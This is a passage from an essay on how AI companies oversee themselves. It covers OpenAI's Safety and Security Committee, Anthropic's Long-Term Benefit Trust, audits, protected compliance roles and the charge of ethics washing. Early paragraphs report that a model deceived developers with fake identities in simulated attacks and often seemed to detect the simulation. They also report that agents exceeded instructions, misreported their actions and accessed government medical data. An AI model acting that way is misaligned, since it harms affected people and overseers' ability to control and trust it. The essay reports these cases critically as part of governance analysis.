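Also in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT‑4.1 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson's explanation that it "is not a frontier model". If true, this is a fair reason for lighter review, because testing every small update exhaustively leaves less time for the dangerous ones. But OpenAI decides which models count as frontier, and it excluded GPT‑4.1 even though it said the model beat some of its existing ones at programming. A company in a hurry to release a model has an obvious interest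 in defining the term narrowly.

OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra to the public less than four weeks after a Critical ability was suspected and only two days after the final designation. It may have used those weeks well, since it reported many new tests and safeguards. But on 28 September, the day the company dropped GPT‑6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published worrying results for GPT‑6 Astra, which was already on the market. Jackson reports that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did, for example by creating fake identities to deceive software developers.

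The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the institute still found the behaviour concerning. OpenAI had called the same model better aligned than its predecessor. Both findings could be correct because the two sets of tests covered different situations. Whether a model passes testing for release can therefore depend on who chose the tests.

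Competition could also lower the standard itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stricter than the other developer's. The argument for this clause is that if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, OpenAI's restrictions mostly inconvenience honest customers. But if several companies had such a clause, they could all end up only a little stricter than the most careless one.

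### Whether a company should decide alone

The best reason to trust internal review after September 2026 is that OpenAI gave up a flagship release shortly before launch because of its own tests. No law or regulator is known to have forced it to. The company's researchers had worked with the model longer than any outsider, and they found the problem before the public could use it. Jackson thinks OpenAI should not have the power to decide whether to release such a model, but he still gives it credit for the decision. He doubts the decision was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

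This was a fairly easy case, though. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so the safety problem was also a product flaw. OpenAI already had a model on sale that was less than a month old, and could expect to fix the problem in the next version. A harder test would be a model that customers love and that endangers only people who never use it, at a time when a competitor has just taken the lead.

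Jackson's main objection is that the public should not have to depend on companies passing such tests. Every company has a financial reason to offer the best model, and a company that behaves well can lose customers to one that doesn't. He adds that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to contain its models, and that it waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

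This argument seems right about incentives. One company's good decision also does not restrain the others, and the people who would be harmed have no vote in any of them. But a government would not necessarily be more careful. The week OpenAI paused its training for the second time, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. If his administration had had the power to decide whether GPT‑6.1 Astra was released, it might have pressed for the launch.

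There is a case for giving both the company and the government a veto, because they protect against different mistakes. The company could still cancel a model for its own reasons, as OpenAI did, and a regulator could stop one that the company wanted to release. However, harmless models would sometimes be delayed because an official had too many to examine. That delay would be easier to justify for a model at the Critical level than for a small update, but someone outside the company would have to check which kind of release it was.

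## How internal roles compare with boards of directors, audits and legal duties

Directors could in principle do some of this checking, since they outrank the chief executive who approves a release. Auditors and employees whom the law protects from their employer could also do some of it. Each group has authority or protection that an ethics board usually lacks, but few people in these groups see a product as early as an ethicist on the product team does.

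### What directors can do, and what they don't see

Directors can dismiss the chief executive, set that person's pay and close a line of business. An ethics board has none of these powers, even when its charter lets it block a product.

Directors usually know much less than the executives they can dismiss. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

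In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but giving no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board can have a clear legal right to dismiss someone and still be unable to enforce the decision if staff and investors side with that person. Employees might have reacted differently if the board had explained its complaint in detail.

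Dismissing the executive would be an odd response to one bad feature. A board that disliked the warmer chatbot would want to change it, but that takes more detailed knowledge than a full board normally has. Boards often hand such subjects to a committee of a few directors.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee was weak at first. When the board formed it in May 2024, Altman was one of its leaders, and its task was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September, after Altman had left the committee, it gained the power to delay launches. A year later, two state officials made the committee harder to weaken.

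OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its parent was a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole right to appoint the business's directors. It also held about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025). The Foundation therefore has a financial interest in the company as well as a mission. If a delayed release cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion it could have spent on charity.

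Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments OpenAI made to Delaware. Others are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Several concern the committee directly:

- It belongs to the Foundation and can halt the release of a model, even one that is within the company's own risk limits.
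- A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the business, but may attend that board's meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
- On safety and security, the business's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.

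This is a veto, probably firmer than Schuett and colleagues expected when they doubted that a body inside a company could make legally binding decisions. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without California's written consent, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. But the memorandum requires only advance notice for OpenAI to change the committee's authority, and it isn't clear how much the attorney general could then do.

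The committee's independence is less impressive. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the business. Delaware asked for only two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to stay off the business's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange this. Directors on both boards must attend annual training on their duty to the mission, and the business's own chief compliance officer helps give that training.

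Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The failed dismissal of 2023 suggests that it did try once. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) retells a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on new models such as GPT‑6 Astra, and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents. There is still no publicly known case of the committee stopping a release against executives' wishes. It may have approved everything, or executives may have withdrawn what it was going to reject.

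The committee gained expertise in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined it. Until 2021 he led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that a committee working in private can hardly meet. Christiano also advises the US government's centre for AI standards. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all model evaluations there, so the government will lose some of his expertise.

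### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, outsiders choose most of the directors but don't decide on releases. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that carries no right to profits. That share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangements should keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company.

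In 2023, the Trust was to choose one of five directors at first and a majority later, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now elects four of seven. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1% of the general vote, enough to fill the other three seats. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, adds that the founders' share leaves the Trust's majority intact, although one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval.

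A single vacancy can remove that majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post, the board in early October had two directors elected by ordinary shareholders, one by investors and three by the Trust. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since May. If the Trust's three directors had opposed the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally have broken the tie. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

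Trustees don't approve individual models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, they have no authority over daily management and strategy. They get advance notice of certain major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and could ask their directors to oppose one. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a stronger power, to block important decisions. The Journal also complained that the Trust's terms were undisclosed, so it is hard to say how such a block would work.

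Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds give this view some support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None is known for research on AI safety. They may still be good at choosing directors, which is their main job.

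People have disputed for years whether anyone can overrule Anthropic's trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders apparently could. In October 2026, the pseudonymous writer found no such power in the company's charter and supposed it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. After reading the share filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust protects Anthropic's mission much better from outside investors than from the people who run the company.

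The existing trustees choose new ones, which protects them from management. But trustees can take jobs at the company. Tino Cuéllar, a trustee since January 2026, stepped down to join Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company while he was a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a job there has a reason to be. A rule that trustees must wait two years after stepping down before joining the company would remove most of that temptation.

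Anthropic's directors, unlike OpenAI's, have to consider stockholders' financial interests even in safety decisions, and balance them against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Under Delaware law, users can't sue to enforce this balancing duty because only stockholders with a fairly large holding can.

### Internal audit

A board that relies on executives for information can employ its own people to check that information. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that companies trying to build AI as capable as people should have such an internal audit team, as the three lines model recommends. The team could find risk procedures that don't work and give whistleblowers someone to talk to.

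In a hypothetical case, a company requires a month-long test before it launches any companion feature. An auditor picks 20 launches from the past year and checks their records. Six had no test, and three others went ahead despite bad results. Each product team knew about its own shortcut, and perhaps had a decent excuse for it, but nobody had put the nine cases together. The auditor can report the pattern to the directors without permission from the executives who approved the launches.

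Schuett's case rests mainly on practice in other industries. He argues that AI companies should adopt existing practices before inventing new ones, though he accepts that these may not be enough. An auditor trained in finance might be able to confirm that a test took place but not judge whether it was a good one. Product teams would also have to keep more records, and users would normally never hear of the findings because they go to the board.

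OpenAI's agreement with California requires the business to have an audit and risk committee made up entirely of independent directors, but it doesn't require an internal audit team to supply that committee with evidence.

### Third-party audit

An outside auditor's career depends less on the company than an employee's does, but the auditor often has to rely more on the company for information. An auditor with access only to the public chatbot can send messages and read the answers. An auditor who can also study the model directly, question staff and read internal test results might discover that the company knew of a problem and launched anyway. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, will let outside evaluators work inside the company.

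Auditors also need criteria. If they check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, a company with a vague framework can pass easily. Facebook's early privacy audits had roughly this weakness. Under a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the company paid the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy programme. In 2017 PwC reported that the controls were working effectively. The two years it examined included December 2015, when Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

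The experiment in Gujarat described earlier suggests that changing who pays and rechecking the results can make auditors more honest. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year, but it lets them choose the auditor, which the plants in the Gujarat experiment could not do. The audit firm can't have sold them other services in the previous year, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The platforms must give the auditor access to data and premises and publish the audit report, though they may remove confidential parts.

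Many companies may escape an audit requirement if they can decide for themselves whether it applies. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), students checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law largely lets employers decide whether their software counts, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

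In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra and cancelled its successor within a month, so a yearly audit will mostly examine past decisions. It could still establish whether the company followed its own rules for each decision, which outsiders can't do today.

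### Laws that protect people inside the company

Apart from directors, the data protection officer has the strongest position of any internal role discussed so far, though Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation doesn't give the officer a veto. The article forbids employers to punish officers for doing their job. Companies must also involve them "properly and in a timely manner" in everything that concerns personal data, and give them the resources they need. Users can contact them directly. The officer can't hold another post that creates a conflict of interest, so a head of marketing would be a poor choice.

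Article 41 of the Digital Services Act creates a similar post at the largest platforms and search engines. These companies must have a compliance function separate from operations, whose head reports directly to the management body and can warn it about risks. The company cannot remove the head without that body's approval. The job covers more than privacy, since these companies must also assess risks to minors and to people's mental wellbeing. However, the article applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a small companion app would not need such an officer even if it were just as harmful.

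The EU's voluntary code of practice for frontier models, described in the first section, also calls for companies to give the people responsible for risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies have considerable freedom in how they organise this.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report that a frontier model poses a catastrophic danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on the investigation, and pass reports to directors every quarter so that a manager can't bury them. But the law protects only staff who work on the most serious safety risks. It counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. An engineer worried about a product's effect on lonely teenagers would have to rely on other laws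 for protection.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The deadline might help safety staff indirectly, because a company that must report an incident that quickly needs someone who hears about it right away.

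The FTC imposed its most extensive oversight requirements on Facebook. In 2019 it alleged that the company had broken the 2012 agreement, and imposed a $5 billion penalty and a new order. Facebook had to review every new or changed product for privacy risks before launch and document its decisions. Its board had to have an independent privacy committee. Only that committee could remove the company's privacy compliance officers, so Mark Zuckerberg could not remove them himself even though he controlled the company. He also had to certify compliance every quarter and faced penalties for false certification. Outside assessors had to gather their own evidence, whereas PwC had been able to rely on what managers said.

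### Whether legal protection works

Legal protection has saved at least some jobs. The German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, citing a reorganisation. German courts held the dismissal invalid because national law allows companies to dismiss these officers only for a serious cause, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that countries may give this extra protection. The EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) alone would have helped less, since it only forbids dismissing officers for doing their job. An employer can give another reason, and outsiders often can't tell whether it is the real one, as in the dispute over Ryan Beiermeister's departure from OpenAI.

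A protected oversight role can still be weak. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, reported on a large survey of data protection officers. Most said that nobody told them how to do their work, but regulators also found officers who lacked resources, had conflicting duties or did not report to top management. Safety employees at Boeing also feared for their pay, even though they had legal authority.

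Facebook's new assessors did better than PwC at finding faults. In 2023 the FTC said the independent assessor had identified gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. The FTC proposed tighter restrictions, which Meta opposed. The assessor's findings are decent evidence that independent fact-gathering helps people notice problems, but weaker evidence that users were better off, because nobody knows how many harmful features the reviews stopped. Meta has since automated much of the review work.

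No study seems to have measured whether protecting an AI company's oversight staff reduces harm to its users. So far, AI laws have created oversight positions more often than they have changed who pays auditors, although creating a position did not by itself make banks safer.

### The bodies side by side

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it can do | When it acts | Who learns of its findings |
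|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board or expert council | Usually the company | What the company shows it | Usually only advise | When the company consults it | Executives, and the public if members speak out |
| Responsible AI team | Managers | Models, data and those plans that product teams share | Test, advise, escalate | From design to launch | Product teams and executives |
| User advocate | Managers | Complaints and user research | Argue, escalate | At any stage, if invited | Product teams and executives |
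| Product review | Managers | The product team's forms and test results | Set conditions, sometimes refuse | Shortly before launch | Product teams and executives |
| Release review | Senior executives | Tests of dangerous abilities, planned safeguards | Recommend or decide | Before a frontier model's release | Executives, and partly the public |
| Board of directors | Shareholders, the OpenAI Foundation, or largely Anthropic's Trust | Mostly executives' reports | Dismiss the chief executive, stop any project | A few times a year, or in a crisis | Directors, seldom the public |
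| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Safety reports and the business board's papers | Halt a release, require safeguards | Before or after release | Directors, and possibly the attorneys general |
| Anthropic's Trust | Existing trustees | Notice of some major steps | Elect and remove most directors | When seats fall vacant, or in a crisis | Directors |
| Internal audit | Usually the board | Records, systems and staff | Report failures to the board | Mostly after decisions | Directors |
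| Third-party auditor | Usually the company | What a contract or law allows | Judge the company against criteria | Often yearly | The company, sometimes regulators and the public |
| Data protection officer | The company | Uses of personal data | Advise, monitor, speak to the regulator | From design onward | Top management, and the regulator if necessary |

### Opening a companion chatbot to teenagers

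Suppose a company sells a warm companion chatbot to adults, and its growth team proposes opening it to 13- to 17-year-olds. The team argues that teenagers already get past the age check and that a version made for them would be safer than the one they use now. This argument is plausible enough that someone has to examine it.

The idea is still easy to change at this stage. An expert council could ask whether teenagers need a companion at all, or whether a polite homework helper would serve them as well. A user advocate could ask teenagers who already use the chatbot why they came and whether they have tried to stop. If the company operates in Europe, it should also involve its data protection officer now, because the chatbot will store children's most private conversations. The directors probably haven't heard of the plan. The board could pass a one-line resolution requiring that directors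 see any proposal that involves minors.

During design, the responsible AI team has the most to contribute. It could stop the chatbot from saying it misses the user, have it suggest calling a friend, and write test conversations in which a simulated 14-year-old hints at self-harm. The data protection officer could object to keeping users' conversations for advertising. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots in force since January 2026, requires companies to give users they know are minors a reminder at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The law doesn't require hourly reminders, so a reviewer who wants them would still have to persuade the product team.

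A month-long trial on teenagers exposes them to the risk it is meant to measure. Product reviewers could start with a few hundred volunteers whose parents agree, and decide in advance when to stop the trial. An outside auditor could check the results before launch if the company gave them access. Release reviewers might have nothing to do, because the company is opening an existing model to teenagers, which doesn't make the model any better at cyberattacks.

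Suppose the trial goes fairly well, but one teenager in 25 sleeps less and sees friends less often. The growth team wants to launch before the school holidays. The product reviewers want a nightly cut-off, and the chief executive sides with the growth team. An ethicist can then do nothing more inside the company unless someone can take the dispute to the board.

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could require the cut-off or stop the launch, but only if its members first decided that teenagers' sleep is a matter of "safety and security". If it is, the business's directors must ignore the lost revenue, which they may consider in an ordinary product decision. The memorandum with California doesn't define "safety and security", though in it OpenAI promises to keep reducing risks to teenagers. At Anthropic, the trustees couldn't forbid the launch themselves. They could urge the directors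 they had elected to oppose it and could replace any who refused, though replacing directors would be a drastic response to a dispute over a bedtime limit.

If the company releases the chatbot without the late-night cut-off for teenagers, the user advocate and support staff will probably see the first complaints, many from parents. A product manager can then add the limit within days. An internal auditor might find out months later that the reviewers had asked for it, and who refused. An employee who wanted to report the decision outside the company could not count on SB 53 for protection, because lost sleep is not a catastrophic risk. If the company were OpenAI, California's attorney general could raise the decision at a quarterly meeting. A family whose child was harmed could sue under SB 243 if the company had broken that law. However, a company that sent reminders every three hours would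 have met the law's reminder requirement, even if the teenager kept chatting through the night.

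## The argument that internal oversight is for show

A company that opened its companion chatbot to teenagers without a nightly cut-off could truthfully tell reporters that an expert council, a responsible AI team and a product review had all examined the plan. Critics call this ethics washing. Ben Green, who edited *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of a computing journal, describes it as using the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation, without any commitment to behave ethically. The argument behind the charge goes roughly like this:

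1. The company chooses who oversees it, what they examine and what information they get.
2. Stopping a profitable product costs the company money.
3. The company gets public credit for having an oversight body, whatever the body changes.
4. So the body will not change the decisions that matter.
5. The body may also delay laws that would change them.

The first three statements are premises, and the fourth is supposed to follow from them. The claim about delayed laws needs its own evidence, because even an oversight body that does some good could delay laws.

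### Four versions of the argument

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, criticises governments as much as companies. The European Commission was then planning ethics guidelines for AI, based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why it didn't simply enforce those rights in digital technology. Nobody could go to court over a broken guideline, and the Commission seemed likely to make the rules binding only after enough companies had publicly broken them. His corporate example is a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team, who repeatedly told a conference panel how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

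Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, made the harshest version of the argument in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). He argued that "ethical AI" was a lobbying strategy. In his account, technology companies accept no regulation, or mild rules that require technical fixes such as tests for bias, but oppose rules that ban a profitable use. Talking about ethics helps them steer lawmakers toward the milder options. In 2019, while San Francisco and three other cities banned face recognition, Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a law that would require tests instead.

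In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) defends moral philosophy against both the companies that misuse it and the critics who dismiss it. In the longer version in *Technology Ethics in Action*, Bietti argues that ethics programmes will benefit the industry more than users as long as the company makes the final decision. For example, an in-house philosopher may be free to ask whether face recognition works equally well on Black faces, but not whether the police should have it at all.

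Metcalf and colleagues are the least suspicious of motives. They don't doubt that ethics staff want to do good work, but they worry that the company's habits will absorb their work.

These differences affect the remedy. If Ochigame is right, giving an ethics board more independence could make things worse, because a respectable board is more useful to lobbyists. Wagner would accept ethics work alongside enforceable rights, and Bietti wants effective laws and outside checks. Metcalf and colleagues think companies would have to question their own faith in talent, technology and markets.

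The argument doesn't require bad intentions. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for oversight that still formally exists but loses influence as competition grows, with reviewers getting less time and several departments sharing responsibility. Frimpong studied Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft through public documents, which can illustrate this process but can't show that competition caused it.

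According to Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), companies typically hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project. The claim that this is typical is hard to support. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activism and research and found considerable variation in how firms use ethics.

### Control over the overseers

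The first premise is true of most ethics boards, but protections in law or a charter can make it false, as they do for Europe's data protection officers and Anthropic's trustees. Overseers picked by the company may still oppose it, as OpenAI's wellbeing council did over adult mode.

A company's control over the agenda is harder to remove, so even an independent and powerful body can end up dealing only with a small question. Meta's Oversight Board has secure funding and can overrule the company on individual posts. Bietti still expects it to serve the company more than users, because it draws attention to those posts and away from the algorithms that decide what billions of people see.

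Having a government appoint the members doesn't necessarily solve this. Bietti cites Taylor and Dencik's account of the European Commission's expert group on AI. After months of discussion about "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should permit, corporate members insisted that the phrase not appear anywhere in the document.

A charter can at least list the subjects a company must bring to the body. For the warmer chatbot, it could require the company to get the council's opinion on any feature meant to increase the time people spend with the product. The company would then have to ask about companionship itself, not only the wording of a reminder to take a break.

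### The cost of stopping and the cost of launching

Stopping a profitable product costs money, but launching it can cost more. Suppose the warmer chatbot would earn $100 million, with a 5% chance of lawsuits and lost customers that cost $1 billion. The expected loss is $50 million, so a company that cares only about money would launch it. If the month-long test leads executives to raise that estimate to 15%, the expected loss becomes $150 million, and the same company would cancel. Reviewers can therefore stop a launch without a veto if executives believe them.

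An employee interviewed by Metcalf and colleagues put it similarly: "ethics ... never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money." Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors in its report for 2018 that ethical problems with AI products could hurt its revenue. OpenAI cancelled GPT‑6.1 Astra, which shows that a company will sometimes give up even a flagship release, though that model's faults would also have annoyed customers.

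Critics can also cite IBM's withdrawal from face recognition in 2020, which Bietti attributes to political pressure after the killing of George Floyd rather than to the company's internal ethics process. If outside pressure can make a company withdraw a product, the ethics board may look unnecessary. But outsiders can press a company only about products they know of, while an employee can warn of the likely backlash before launch.

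The premise is strongest when the people harmed can't cost the company money, like the woman in the fake nude picture, who may have no account to cancel. Competition makes this worse. One executive told Metcalf and colleagues that following rules that "kind of don't even exist" puts a company at a disadvantage.

Stopping is also expensive because many customers like warm chatbots. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that criticism of AI can obscure people's own responsibility for the values and behaviour these systems embody. That warning seems fair for adults who knowingly choose a flattering product, but much less fair for people who can't see how it affects them.

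### Whether the company gets credit

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, summarises ethics washing as the charge that ethics becomes a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. But an oversight body can also damage a company's reputation. Google would have looked better if it had never announced its short-lived advisory council, and Timnit Gebru's departure also harmed the company's reputation.

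The public doesn't seem easy to impress either. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a poll of American adults, 43% thought that the regulations AI companies propose for their own industry are designed mainly to benefit the companies. Only 9% thought they are designed mainly to protect the public. (The question was about proposed regulations, so people might judge an ethics board more kindly.)

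A company loses credit only when people hear that its oversight has failed, and it can make them less likely to hear. Bietti reports that Apple barred its in-house philosopher, Joshua Cohen, from public appearances, and that Microsoft's AI ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions. A company that wanted a body only for show would do better to appoint discreet employees than famous outsiders, who resign publicly. Such a body would earn less public credit, but the company could still mention it to lawmakers and job applicants.

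So the third premise is doubtful as a general rule. An oversight body brings a company credit for a while, but the company is more likely to lose that credit if the body's members are free to talk.

### Why the known cases mislead

Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that a company has reasons to ignore its overseers. The public record is poor evidence of whether companies usually do so.

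Oversight can look worse than it is because failures get into the news and successful objections seldom do. This also affects the record of ethics boards. Metcalf and colleagues add that companies seldom mention biases they find in their own products until someone challenges them in public. Oversight can also look better than it is, because companies decide which successes to announce and will tend to pick ones that make them look careful without revealing anything awkward.

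These biases don't simply cancel out. Suppose reviewers at each of two companies object to 50 launches. Their objections change the product 20 times at the first company and twice at the second. Each company announces two successes, and one in ten of the objections it ignored leads to a scandal later.

| Invented company | Objections | Products changed | Successes announced | Scandals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
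| Working review | 50 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Mostly decorative review | 50 | 2 | 2 | about 5 |

The two companies look nearly the same from outside, although the first company's reviewers changed ten times as many products. People would misjudge the first company if they concluded from the scandals that internal oversight never works, or the second if they trusted the announcements.

The phrase "decisions that matter" also makes the argument impossible to disprove if a critic assumes that every change a company accepts must have been unimportant. Critics are sometimes right to suspect this, though. Ochigame describes how the Partnership on AI, a group founded by large technology companies, drafted a statement on software that scores defendants to help decide whether to jail them before trial. Ochigame's group wanted the statement to oppose such software, but the final version conceded only that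 many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone. None of the major companies in the Partnership sold these scoring tools, so the concession did not hurt their business.

In a fairer test, critics would say beforehand which decisions matter. For a chatbot company, a good candidate would be dropping a target for daily use rather than adding a break reminder, though a reminder might help some users.

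### Whether internal oversight delays regulation

The best evidence for a delay comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on how voters, environmental activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect on activists and officials is striking because they presumably know the subject and have seen such promises before.

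The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. In the 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues had reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. If AI works the same way, one company's ethics board probably does little to delay legislation, and a modest promise from all the leading developers together is more likely to persuade a legislator to wait.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people compared possible forms of AI regulation. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority, and safety to innovation. Trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulation. These results seem to count against the claim that internal oversight weakens demand for regulation, but they do not rule it out, because people can prefer government rules in a survey and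 still feel less urgency after hearing that companies are handling the problem.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of strong regulation, but this link was no longer significant once the analysis included how risky they thought AI was. Trust in companies may therefore reduce support for regulation mainly by making AI seem less dangerous. An ethics board that reassures people could have the same effect, although these findings are correlations and the study didn't test the effect of ethics boards.

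Ethics boards haven't prevented regulation. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have all passed AI laws since companies began setting up these boards. The laws might have come sooner without the boards, but there is no way to know.

Internal staff arguably make regulation workable. A law can require a risk assessment, but somebody inside the company has to carry it out and answer the regulator's questions. Lawmakers can also copy procedures that companies have already tried. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which leading companies had been writing voluntarily. Some internal bodies have even asked for outside control. Axon's ethics board, for instance, recognised that public oversight of face recognition is important.

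Ochigame would probably answer that laws built on company practice are the mild kind that large companies prefer, since they can afford specialists to comply and smaller rivals often can't. This is a good reason to check whether a law requires anything that companies weren't already doing, but a weaker reason to do without the specialists, because companies would need them even more to comply with a strict law.

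### How to recognise a working body

Wagner proposes six minimum criteria for taking a company's or government's ethical commitments seriously:

- It involves everyone affected, early and regularly.
- It allows independent oversight from outside.
- It explains how and why it reached its decisions.
- It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify the choice.
- It doesn't use ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights.
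- It states how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens when they conflict.

These six would expose many empty promises. But a company could satisfy them all and still never change a launch, so outsiders also need signs that the body affects decisions.

| Sign | What would suggest a working body | How the sign could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Published refusals | The company names products it stopped and gives reasons | It may publish only refusals that cost little |
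| Written answers to advice | Executives respond to each recommendation and accept some unwelcome ones | They may answer politely and accept nothing important |
| Budget | The body can pay for its own tests, and keeps its funding after a dispute | The money may go to conferences and reports |
| Dismissals | People who object keep their jobs and win promotion as often as colleagues | Nobody may have dared to object |
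| Launches changed after objection | Dated plans differ before and after the objection | The team may have planned the change anyway, or asked for too much so that it could give something up |

Launches that changed because of an objection are the most direct evidence that a review works, and a company could let an auditor check them without publishing its product plans. Suppose an auditor picks 20 of the 50 objections at random at each of the two invented companies and compares the product plans from before and after each objection. The auditor would find that about eight of the 20 changed the product at the company with the working review, and about one at the other. The auditor should also ask who raised the objections and where those people work now.
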